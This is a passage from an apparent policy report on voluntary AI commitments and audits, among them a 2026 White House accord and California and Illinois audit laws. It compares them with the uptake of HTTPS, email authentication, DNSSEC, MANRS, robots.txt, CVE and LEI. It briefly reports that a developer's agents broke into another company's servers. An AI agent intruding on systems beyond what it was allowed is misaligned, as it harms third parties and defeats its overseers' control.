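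The scoring method came from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each developer annually on 100 questions covering the data and computing power behind its model, the model's risks, and how people use it. Like the AI Agent Index, it measures only what companies disclose, but because it is repeated each year, it at least shows whether a company discloses more than it did the year before.

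The most serious limit is that the scores can't show what the promises changed, because nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed and no similar group declined to sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing, describing what it did for each promise and whether it would have done the same without signing.

### How long a promise lasts

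The companies said they intended to keep the 2023 commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Nobody withdrew them after the Biden administration ended, although President Biden's executive order on AI was rescinded. The July 2023 version covered very little, however, because it applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had released by then, including GPT-4. A developer that always stayed slightly behind the best model of 2023 would have had no obligations under it. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best, so it covered each new flagship.

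A company can also conclude that voluntary checks are not enough. In March 2024 Anthropic wrote that outside testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that developers, governments and researchers first had to try out what such tests should look like. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the time for such trials had passed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state bill on AI audits, he compared advanced models to aircraft and wanted the law to require testing by a qualified outsider and block the release of models that fail. In the race model of voluntary commitments, a developer that takes precautions alone loses to one that doesn't. The change in position fits this model because a law binds both developers.

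### The White House accord of September 2026

At the federal level, by contrast, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. All of the companies except xAI had already signed the 2023 commitments.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team has to make sure the monitoring works and fix problems. An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the team and the auditor.

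The auditor's task is therefore more like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit than a test of a model, but the accord is more specific than the standard about what the controls must prevent. A company that had let its agents break into another company's servers, as OpenAI did in July, would have trouble claiming that its controls worked.

No legal mechanism enforces the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", and the White House announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The signatories could enforce the accord against one another, as developers do in the race model, but antitrust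 law may make this risky. Crowell & Moring warn that the signatories' plan to "meet regularly to establish standards" could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, and an agreement to punish a competitor that cuts corners would probably strengthen such claims.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said each signatory had agreed that by the end of 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will set up its controls. By the end of January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review whether they comply with the accord.

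These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because outsiders can find out on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. The audit itself will be harder for them to judge, since the auditor reports to the board. Oddly, the companies have to choose an auditor a month before they have to settle the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably use, so the first auditors may have to help decide what to audit.

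### Who may audit

The accord calls for an independent auditor but does not define one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes this as a critical gap, because it leaves open who is qualified, what independence requires, and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise but have audits of very different quality, for example if one hires a firm that helped design its controls or agrees on a scope that leaves out the main risks.

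Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and certified Anthropic's AI management system in 2025. She therefore has a financial interest in rules that favour accredited firms, and one of the accord's signatories is already her customer. Her factual point is still correct, since the accord's short text settles none of these questions. She writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and audit firms know how to examine controls and evidence, but that neither skill qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. She wants auditors to disclose their business relationships, use defined criteria, explain their methods and have someone independent review their work.

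Other schemes and proposals have answered Desai's questions in different ways.

| Scheme | Must developers have the audit? | Rule on independence | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | "Independent", not defined | The company and its board committee |
| California's two laws of 2026 | No | No control by the client, and no fee that depends on the result | The company, which receives the report |
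| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly, for the largest developers | The report must list conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them | State officials in full, the public in summary |
| Draft Great American AI Act (federal) | Yes, twice a year, for large frontier developers | A federal centre would license auditors and write conflict rules | The centre, which would publish combined findings |
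| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | Yes, regularly | No financial interest in the developer | The public, through a review that the evaluator publishes |

Anthropic's proposal goes furthest. The evaluator would see the uncensored version of the company's risk report and its most capable models, and could publish concerns about how the company behaved during the review. Anthropic also suggests that governments could pay evaluators, or that developers could pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on one developer's fees. A common fund would remove much of the incentive to be lenient that models of certification predict. Under California's more modest approach, auditors may charge the company they assess a market rate, but the company can't make the payment conditional on a good result. This prevents companies from openly buying approval, but an auditor who wants next year's contract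 still has a reason to be lenient.

### A government review with a secret standard

The federal government's second voluntary scheme, which Trump ordered in June 2026, is for examining the most advanced models before release. In August the White House discussed the review framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but said it would not publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies will know the details.

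Parts of such a review may have to stay secret, since a published test for whether a model can help build a weapon would also instruct people who want to build one. But a secret standard can't work as a mark that helps careful developers stand out, because customers who hear that a model passed don't know what it passed. Smaller developers also object to the arrangement. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one critic called it a "licensing regime" and that others warn the government may be deciding who gets a head start. If only companies that know the rules can prepare for them, the main benefit of joining may be learning the rules.

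### Legal protection as a reward in California

Developers have reason to want protection from lawsuits. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, Duball reports. California considered a large reward of this kind but settled on a small one.

An early version of California's bill SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This was close to the liability safe harbour that the US telecommunications agency had raised as a possibility in 2024.

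The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no such presumption. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit by a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A developer may show the audit to the court, which decides how much it proves.

An example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a serious accident leads to a claim for 20 million, and a developer without an audit loses 50 percent of these cases. An audited developer loses 20 percent if the audit creates a presumption of reasonable care, and 45 percent if it is only relevant evidence. A careful developer faces an average of one claim every ten years, and a careless one faces three. An audit costs 200,000 a year, and both developers pass.

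| Average yearly saving from the audit | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of reasonable care | 600,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Relevant evidence only | 100,000 | 300,000 |

Both developers buy the audit if it earns them the presumption, but only the careless one buys it for the weaker reward, because it expects to be in court more often. Legal protection therefore tends to attract the companies that most need it, which is adverse selection unless the auditor is strict enough to turn them away or make them improve. Courts provide some defence, because an injured person's lawyers will look for proof that the developer was careless, and an audit helps the developer little if they find it. The outcome still depends mostly on how strict the auditor is, and California has focused its effort on that.

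California's SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set rules for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. The agency can suspend or remove these auditors for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor records. It must state publicly that it does not endorse any AI system. The law explicitly allows developers to operate in California without an audit. It also gives audited suppliers no preference when the state buys software, although that would be a simple way for a government to reward them.

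A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit may fall outside it. Auditors must print their registration number in their advertising, and anyone can report misconduct to the agency. The law imposes requirements on auditors but not on developers, and it gives the state a role like that of an accreditation body.

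Lawmakers weakened one safeguard before passing the law. An earlier draft banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, and generally prohibits relationships that would impair their independence. An auditor who hopes to work for the client later may not be fully independent.

SB 813 also lost its higher tier, an "advanced safety standard" that the July version would have created for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum. Supporters such as the Alliance for Secure AI liked that tier because it gave careful developers a credible way to prove that they were careful. An audit that shows only legal compliance can't do this, since every company is supposed to obey the law. The enacted version lets designated auditors assess risks more broadly, but California no longer plans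 to publish an advanced standard for them to use.

No developer has benefited from SB 813 yet, because it takes effect in January 2027 and the agency has another year to write its rules.

### Connecticut and the United Kingdom

Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection will run a pilot in which private bodies check whether companies comply with state laws on AI and data privacy. The department may approve up to five such bodies, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The Assembly's analysis places the pilot in bill SB 5, but Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification and sponsored California's SB 813, places it in HB 5222. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, gives the start date as 1 July 2027, so there is no uptake to report.

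In Fathom's announcement, Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, says the idea behind the pilot is that the government decides what counts as safe, licensed experts check it, and companies volunteer because they want the benefits of being verified. A company that passes would at least have outside evidence that it obeys state law, which could help if a regulator or customer asks. The department can learn from the pilot whether that is enough to attract volunteers, provided it also asks the companies that stay away why they did so.

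The United Kingdom has concentrated on the supply of auditors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out plans to support companies that check AI systems for others. It counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which together added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. According to the roadmap, this contribution could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to the use of AI, which would mean growth of about 30 percent a year.

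These figures count sellers of assurance, only a small share of which are independent third parties. They don't show how many AI developers bought an audit or why. The government adopted the policy mainly to promote economic growth, on the theory that businesses will use more AI if someone they trust has checked it. The experiment in which people could earn money by picking good AI systems gives some reason to doubt this, because accuracy figures improved people's choices but did not lead them to use AI more. The government that published the roadmap has since left office.

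### A step towards regulation or a substitute for it

In 2025 business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed an earlier version of the auditor registry and called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". They wrote that auditors had no common standards and that nobody held them accountable. According to the committee analysis, this was probably why California had never passed a law requiring AI audits. Lawmakers had dropped audit requirements from several bills, including the state's 2025 law on advanced AI.

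On this reading, the optional schemes make a later mandate easier by removing the best argument against it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the California laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". Business groups' complaints suggest that they also expect optional standards to become more binding. The Chamber of Commerce asked whether the standards would be advisory or would become "de facto regulatory benchmarks". TechNet objected that, with Ohio and Connecticut working on similar schemes, developers might face several conflicting sets of best practices.

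OpenAI also treats voluntary measures as preparation for law. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from OpenAI, lists the White House commitments among the existing "building blocks" of a national system, and the company has said it would prefer federal law to require independent assessments. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said of the accord that "this is a start". According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time".

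Critics fear that promises will replace law. The accord came while Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress could not agree on any. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. Promises may do harm because, according to Wang and colleagues, a public commitment can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing. Politicians who believe the company is acting have less reason to legislate.

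Evidence from the states does not support the strongest version of the fear that voluntary schemes displace mandates. California's audit mandates failed before its optional scheme existed, so the scheme can't have displaced them. Illinois passed a mandate in 2026, three years after most large developers had made public promises, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The federal case is harder to judge. Three years after the 2023 commitments, Congress had still not passed the regulation that was supposed to replace them, but it might have been just as divided without them. Opponents of a federal law can cite the accord, and its first audits will probably influence the debate whether or not they are strict.

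In Illinois, SB 315 makes yearly outside audits compulsory for developers of large models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any serious departures, and describes the company's internal controls. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can read the reports, and the company has to publish a summary. Google and Meta earn far more than the threshold, so if the law covers their models, they will need an audit in Illinois whether or not they keep their promise to the White House.

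From then on, audits of the largest developers will provide little evidence of why companies volunteer. Smaller developers will still have a choice, but they will be at a disadvantage. SB 813 tells California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. A large developer could therefore use its compulsory Illinois audit to join the Californian scheme at little extra cost, while a small developer would have to pay for an audit just to join.

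## How internet standards and identifiers spread before AI

AI identifiers and audit certificates are too new to show whether early growth lasts, or whether members behave better than they otherwise would have. Older schemes for the web, email and finance have run for more than ten years. Researchers have counted their users over that time, so uptake can be compared with events that may have caused it, such as a price cut or a large company's new rule.

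### Free certificates and browser warnings

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. To offer it, a site needs a certificate from an organisation that browsers trust, confirming that the applicant controls the site's address. For years, site owners usually had to buy this certificate and install it by hand. In December 2015, Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates to the public, with software that requests and renews them automatically. At that time, a little under 40 percent of the pages that Firefox users loaded came over HTTPS. The share was close to 50 percent a year later and about 80 percent by early 2020.

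Some sites that adopted Let's Encrypt already used HTTPS. Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues (2016), in *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt*, analysed records of more than 18 million certificates. They thought the service could bring HTTPS to countries that had recently come online, but they also found signs that some popular sites had moved to it from expensive or untrustworthy certificate companies. Such a switch adds to Let's Encrypt's count without increasing the number of encrypted sites. A few domains also obtained a large number of certificates, so the count is a poor measure of how many owners decided to encrypt.

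The lower price of certificates probably caused much of the rise in HTTPS use. Network effects hardly mattered, because every browser already supported HTTPS, so a site protected its visitors from the day it installed a certificate, whatever other sites did. Browser makers then added pressure. From July 2018, Google's Chrome marked every page without HTTPS as "Not secure". More than half of page loads already used HTTPS by then, so the warning can't explain the first part of the rise, although some site owners may have acted early because Google had announced its plan in 2016.

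The order of these two events probably helped. If Chrome had put the warning on most of the web in 2015, users might have learned to ignore it, and small sites would have had to pay to remove it. By 2018 fewer sites triggered the warning, and their owners could remove it for free.

### A paid trust mark that browsers removed

Companies could also buy a more expensive "extended validation" (EV) certificate. The certificate company spent days or weeks confirming the buyer's legal identity, and browsers then showed the buyer's legal name beside the web address. A fraudster can copy a seal such as TRUSTe's from a shop's page, but the browser itself displayed the EV name. If customers looked for the name before typing in a password, honest companies would have had a good reason to pay for the certificate.

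In January 2019 Google hid the company name that Chrome displayed for sites with EV certificates from 1 percent of users and kept it visible for another 1 percent, with millions of users in each group. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) compared what the two groups did on those sites over two weeks.

| What users did on EV sites | Name visible | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
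| Submitted a form, per 100 page visits | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Accepted Chrome's offer to fill in card details | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| Left the page by closing the tab | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| Opened the panel with details about the site | 0.25% | 0.02% |

The only clear difference was that users clicked on the large EV name more often than on the plain padlock. They rarely did anything in the panel that opened, so many of the clicks may have been accidental. The researchers also looked at the 20 most visited EV sites separately. One lost visits, with about 14 per user instead of 19, and the rest showed no difference that remained after correcting for the number of sites tested.

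In a separate survey, 1,242 people in the US and Britain saw a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC. Some saw an EV name with the wrong country, such as Mexico or Russia. No more than 8 percent of any group noticed anything odd about the country, and people shown the wrong country felt as comfortable logging in as the others. The name could also confuse people who did look at it. For example, the budgeting site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc."

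Chrome 77 moved the certificate holder's name out of the address bar in September 2019. *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* (O'Brien, 2019) had announced the change a month earlier. Mozilla planned the same for Firefox 70 that October. According to the security company Duo, Mozilla doubted that users notice when a positive sign is missing. Google ran the main experiment on its own browser, but Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info* also cites earlier academic studies with similar results and acknowledges that no single study is conclusive.

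The experiment tested the case that matters most to buyers of a mark, where a site looks normal except that the mark is missing. In the MyJob experiments on AI labels, participants thought slightly worse of an unlabelled system after reading that it had no label. Chrome's users got no such notice and behaved as before. Thompson and colleagues conclude that browsers should interrupt users with warnings about dangerous sites instead of marking good sites with a symbol.

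### Email authentication

Anyone can write a bank's address in the "from" line of an email. Three standards help the receiving mail service detect forged addresses. Under SPF, the owner of a domain such as bank.com publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message. DMARC lets the owner ask receivers to deliver messages that fail these checks anyway ("none"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject").

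SPF use among the million most popular domains rose from 36.7 percent in 2014 to 73.6 percent in 2020, according to earlier studies that *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) compiles. The same studies show that use of DMARC, a newer standard, rose only from 0.5 percent in 2014 to 5.1 percent in 2018. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found DMARC on 4.6 percent of the top million domains in 2017, a small increase over two years.

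*Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) points out that these standards bring their main benefits only after enough domains publish records, which fits the theory of critical mass. A mail service can't refuse every unauthenticated message while most honest senders are unauthenticated, so a domain owner who publishes a record gains little. The paper suggests that large mail providers or policymakers might have to require records from sensitive senders such as banks.

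In 2017, a US government directive gave federal agencies one year to adopt the standards and set DMARC to "reject". The share of agencies' domains with DMARC rose from about 14 percent to over 91 percent within eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026). Among popular domains in general, DMARC had taken four years to go from 0.5 to 5 percent.

Google and Yahoo then used their position as receivers to require authentication. From February 2024, Google required anyone who sent more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and Yahoo set similar conditions for bulk senders. Google reported that its users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages that year. This figure counts messages instead of domains, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier percentages. The new rule is the most likely explanation for such a large fall within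 a year, because businesses that rely on email can't give up Gmail's users.

The rule required less than the federal directive, because Google accepts a DMARC policy of "none", which lets senders comply without asking anyone to stop forged messages. SPF records can be just as weak. About half of the 12.8 million domains that *Lazy Gatekeepers* scanned had one, but roughly a third of those allowed mail from more than 100,000 internet addresses, which gives a forger many places to send from. A gatekeeper that checks only whether a record exists will therefore accept some records that give no protection.

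### Discounts for signed domains

The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.org into the numeric address of a server. DNSSEC adds signatures to these answers so that an attacker can't redirect visitors to a fake server. It works only if the domain's owner, or the company that manages the domain, signs the domain's records, the registry that runs the ending, such as .org, publishes a matching record, and the visitor's internet provider checks the signatures.

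Few domains under the largest endings have met the first two conditions. *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* (2020) reports that about 1 percent of .com, .net and .org domains published a key. Little had changed five years later, when *Overcoming DNSSEC Islands of Security* (2025) put full compliance among .org domains at 0.31 percent and partial compliance at over 1 percent.

Some national registries offered a discount to registrars, the companies that sell domain names to the public, for each domain they signed with DNSSEC. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) reports that 54.84 percent of domains under Sweden's .se ending were signed, and calls price incentives the main driver of uptake. The discount works because registrars can sign many domains at once. A registrar that signs 100,000 domains and gets 0.30 off the yearly fee for each saves 30,000 a year by changing its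 software once. An individual owner would have to learn about DNSSEC to save 0.30, and most Swedish owners probably never made a decision about it.

This evidence compares countries, so it doesn't show how much any one discount added. Sweden's was the first national registry to sign its own domain ending, in 2005, so its share might have been above average even without a discount.

The quality of the signatures is a bigger concern. The DNS abuse study counted 212 million unsigned domains, 9 million with correct signatures and 6 million with faulty ones, so two in five signed domains lacked working protection. *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* reports a common fault: over 30 percent of signed domains lack a record at the registry, and without it nobody can verify the signature. Other mistakes do more damage, because a provider that checks signatures may treat a faulty one as an attack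 and fail to reach the website. A discount for every signed domain rewards faulty signatures as well as correct ones unless the registry tests each signature first.

Engineers also tried a workaround for domains whose parent registries had not joined, letting providers look up the missing records in a separate central registry. This filled the gap for a while, but everyone who used it had to rely on whoever ran that registry.

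Mandates did not always help, and one that nobody checks may achieve less than a discount. *Security of Alerting Authorities in the WWW* (2020) examined the websites of US organisations that issue emergency alerts. Fewer than 10 percent of their .gov domains had DNSSEC, although the paper describes it as mandatory for them, compared with about 90 percent in an earlier sample of government organisations. The email directive, by contrast, covered a defined list of agencies and set a deadline, so it was easy to identify an agency that fell behind.

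### A voluntary badge for network operators

Companies that run the internet's networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. Nothing in this system prevents a network from claiming somebody else's addresses, by mistake or to steal traffic. Network operators started Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) in 2014. Its members must, in particular, register the addresses they use and check their customers' claims before passing them on. The Internet Society, a non-profit, runs the scheme.

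MANRS is a useful comparison for AI audit marks because outsiders can measure its members' conduct. Networks announce their claims publicly, and anybody can check them against the registries. Du, Testart and colleagues (2022), in *Mind Your MANRS*, made this comparison for May 2022, when MANRS had about 870 member networks. They paid special attention to the newer registry, in which address holders cryptographically sign their entries.

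| Measure, May 2022 | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Address space with signed registry entries | 58.2% | 30.2% |
| Small networks with valid signed entries for everything they announce | About 60% | 25% |
| Medium networks, same test | 41% | 24% |
| Large networks, same test | 13% | 6% |
| Highest share of faulty customer claims that any large network passed on | Under 15% | 41% |
| Typical large network's share of announcements that match the older, unsigned registry | 63.5% | 84% |

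Members did better on nearly every measure, but not on the older registry. Du and colleagues suspect that networks stop maintaining their old entries once they sign new ones.

Over 83 percent of members met the requirement to check customers' claims, but this figure includes networks that carry no traffic for others and so have nothing to check. Of the 435 members that do carry traffic for others, 301 (69 percent) complied fully. None of the 24 large members did. Operators could also choose which of their networks to enrol, much as a company chooses the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and 30 percent left some out. In the few cases the researchers examined closely, the networks left out mostly behaved well, so operators were probably not hiding their worst ones.

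It is harder to say whether joining MANRS changed members' conduct. Members' signed address space grew quickly after 2020, when MANRS opened a programme for cloud companies and attracted large ones such as Amazon and Cloudflare. The programme may have pushed these companies to register their addresses, or they may have been planning to do so anyway. *Withdrawing the BGP Re-Routing Curtain* (2018) found signs of stricter filtering among the first 120 or so members. This would be expected if careful operators joined first, but membership may also have had an effect.

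Optional tasks are a better test of members' attitudes than required ones, since members can skip them and stay in the scheme. MANRS recommends, but does not require, that internet providers block outgoing traffic with forged sender addresses. Research from 2019 that Du and colleagues cite found no evidence that members did so more often than others. *Martians Among Us* (2025) found that 6,922 networks, including 359 MANRS members, let through packets in 2023 with addresses that should never appear on the public internet.

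The scheme rarely punishes members. The Internet Society sends them private monthly reports and does not publish the names of those that fall short. *Studying Conformance of MANRS Members* (Du, 2023) found that 85 percent of members met both main requirements by November 2022. Du and colleagues also contacted six operators whose networks did not comply. Five replied, and two of them fixed the faults, while staff at two others had never heard of the monthly reports. The sample is tiny, but the two repairs are the study's most direct evidence that operators changed their conduct, and they came after an outsider told them about specific errors.

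Operators also gain little from good behaviour. When one network hijacks another's addresses, the damage usually falls on a customer, so the operator that should have checked the claim loses little. Similarly, demand for AI audits that protect strangers is weaker because the people who benefit are not the ones paying for the audits.

### Requests that nobody has to obey

Since 1994, websites have been able to publish a file called robots.txt that asks crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. The file is free and takes minutes to write. Websites began using it against AI companies after OpenAI announced its GPTBot crawler in the summer of 2023. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text under such restrictions in the web collections that AI developers use for training rose from almost none to more than 5 percent. Chowdhury notes that the share was more than a quarter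 among the most actively maintained sites.

By August and September 2025, 10.6 percent of the top million websites fully blocked GPTBot and 9.1 percent blocked Anthropic's ClaudeBot, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Fewer sites blocked crawlers that might send them visitors. About 6 percent blocked the crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company, and only 4 percent blocked Google's search crawler. These figures are low given that blocking is free. Some site owners may not know they can block crawlers, and others may fear disappearing from AI search results.

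Compliance with robots.txt varies by crawler. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found moderate compliance among AI bots and another that found general compliance by the major crawlers. Some apparent violations came from impostors using a well-known crawler's name. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) describes a small test in which seven AI bots visited a site. Six came from companies that had promised to obey the file, and they did. The seventh, Bytespider, ignored it, and its owner, ByteDance, had made no such promise. The paper's own larger study found that bots obeyed strict instructions less often than mild ones, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

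A company can also stop using its crawler's declared name. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity used undeclared names and changing network addresses to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its crawler. Perplexity disputed the report. A request in a file asking crawlers to stay away restrains only companies that choose to follow it. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) tested both these requests and services that block AI crawlers at the network, and concluded that blocking protects a site better.

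Do Not Track, a browser setting that appeared around 2011, had an even weaker position. It asked each website a user visited not to track them across the web. Websites had no duty to respond, and most ignored it because tracking earned them money. In 2012 Microsoft switched the setting on by default in the new version of Internet Explorer. Websites then received the request millions of times a day, but the default also gave advertisers a reason to disregard it. They said they wouldn't honour a choice that users had not made themselves. The working group writing the standard closed in 2019, and Apple removed the setting from its browser the same year.

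### Numbers for software flaws

In the 1990s, each security company had its own names for the same software flaws, so customers could not easily compare warnings from different companies. The non-profit research organisation MITRE began a common list, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), in 1999. Each flaw gets a number, which lets people and programs know that they are referring to the same flaw but does not certify the product or its maker.

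The list started with 321 entries. By April 2002 it had 2,032, and 75 vendors of security products had promised to use its names, according to the mailing list Information Security News. MITRE offered to check such claims. By January 2006, more than 140 organisations had declared that over 230 products would be compatible, but only 53 products had earned official status, according to the blog Shostack + Friends (2006). The gap did little harm, because users can check a security tool's numbers against the list themselves, and wrong numbers soon annoy them.

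CVE had a strong network effect from the start, because a company that used CVE numbers could combine its data with that of every other company that used them. But MITRE's staff wrote nearly every entry, and they fell behind as the number of flaws grew. In October 2016 the programme let outside organisations, mostly software makers, assign numbers and publish entries for their own products.

| | 2016 | 2020 | September 2024 |
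|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations that can assign numbers | 24 | 144 | 408 |
| Entries published in the year | 6,457 | 18,364 | 28,392 (nine months) |
| Share of entries written by volunteer organisations | 0% | 58% | 84% |

These figures come from the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024), which elsewhere gives 45 organisations for 2016, so the growth may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Software makers joined for reasons that had little to do with public trust, such as controlling when entries about their own flaws appear and how those entries describe them. Joining also became much easier. A Microsoft manager recalls that reserving a number once took days or weeks and now takes seconds.

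Members can also keep quiet about flaws. The CVE programme's founders say some organisations still delay disclosure because they fear customers will see a reported flaw as a sign of poor work. But a company with many CVE entries may be looking harder for flaws than its rivals. A public registry of AI incidents could have the same problem, and the most open developer might look the most dangerous.

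Letting members write their own entries solved the staff shortage but created a quality problem. Submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and AI models that find flaws are now adding to the load, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that funds the programme, says that a "Growth Era" is giving way to a "Quality Era". Another weakness is that CISA alone pays for the programme, although companies around the world rely on the list. In April 2025 the agency extended the contract by eleven months on the day it was due to run out, as Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding* reports.

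### A company code that became compulsory

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for companies and funds that take part in financial transactions. Anyone can look up a code in a public database to find out whose it is. Regulators promoted the system, which started in 2012, because during the financial crisis banks and supervisors had struggled to work out who owed money to whom.

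The LEI system issued about 19,000 new codes in the first quarter of 2017, according to WatersTechnology's *LEI Uptake Still Brisk Post-Mifid II Deadline* (2018). By September about 530,000 existed, Funds Europe reports. MiFID II, an EU law on financial markets, was due to apply from January 2018. Its rules barred investment firms from carrying out a reportable trade for a client that was eligible for a code but had none, which ESMA (2018), the EU's markets regulator, summed up as "No-LEI No-Trade".

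Companies then obtained nearly 400,000 codes in the last quarter of 2017, about twenty times as many as in the first. They obtained another 167,353 in the next quarter, bringing the total above 1.1 million, according to Markets Media's *LEI issuance to continue to rise* (2018). The rush might have been greater if ESMA had not granted a six-month delay in December, when many clients still had no code.

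Growth slowed once the rule was in force. The number of codes rose from about 1.2 million in 2018 to almost 1.8 million in March 2021, roughly 55,000 a quarter. DTCC, which settles securities trades in the United States, blames the slow growth on the lack of a broader legal requirement, and notes that Asia lagged behind regions where trade reporting rules require the code.

MiFID II barred brokers from trading for companies that lacked a code, rather than fining the companies, so every broker had to enforce the requirement. Even the half million codes from before the rule are weak evidence of voluntary demand, because EU rules on derivatives had caused an earlier rush. By the time the delay ended in July 2018, 89 regulations used the code, according to A-Team Insight's *Stephan Wolf Discusses this Week’s MiFID II LEI Mandate*, so nobody could say exactly how many codes MiFID II had added.

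Many holders lost interest after they got their code. Richard Young, who worked on a related numbering scheme for securities, estimated in 2017 that about a third of codes had lapsed because the holder had not made the required updates. A code that proves a company's identity on the day of a trade is useful to the trader even if the address in the database later goes out of date. Outdated entries harm people who look them up later, and those people cannot make the holder update them.

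### How closely these cases resemble AI schemes

Email authentication is the closest match for Web Bot Auth. In both, the sender publishes a key or a list on its own domain, and the receiver decides what to do with anyone who fails the check. But email is more concentrated. A company that sends newsletters can't avoid Gmail, while an AI agent blocked by one network company can still visit most of the web. Pressure from Cloudflare alone would therefore probably get fewer operators to adopt the standard than Google's rule did with email senders. An ordinary HTTPS certificate is also an identifier, since it shows who controls an address but not whether they are honest.

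The EV name looked like a safety label but confirmed only the certificate buyer's legal identity. The Chrome experiment shows that people can ignore a mark for years while companies keep paying for it. It doesn't prove that users would ignore a label certifying that an AI system is safe for their children, because they may care more about that.

MANRS is the nearest equivalent of an AI audit mark, but it has no auditor. Outsiders can check compliance using public routing data, a check that AI schemes lack, so its good but incomplete compliance may be better than an AI pledge could achieve without an audit. Outsiders can also check compliance with robots.txt, which makes it a poor model for AI schemes in general. It is a good model for the signed statements of purpose that Chowdhury proposes for agents, which matter only if somebody takes action when a statement is a lie.

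An AI incident list could copy the CVE registry, since developers, insurers and researchers would all benefit from using the same number for the same failure. The LEI registry is closer to one that ties agents to legal persons. Its history suggests that such a registry would stay small until a bank or shop refused to deal with unregistered agents, or a law required registration.

| Case | Before | What changed | After | What did most of the work | Closest AI equivalent |
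|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Under 40% of page loads (2015) | Free certificates, then browser warnings | About 80% (2020) | Price, then browser makers as gatekeepers | Agent identifier |
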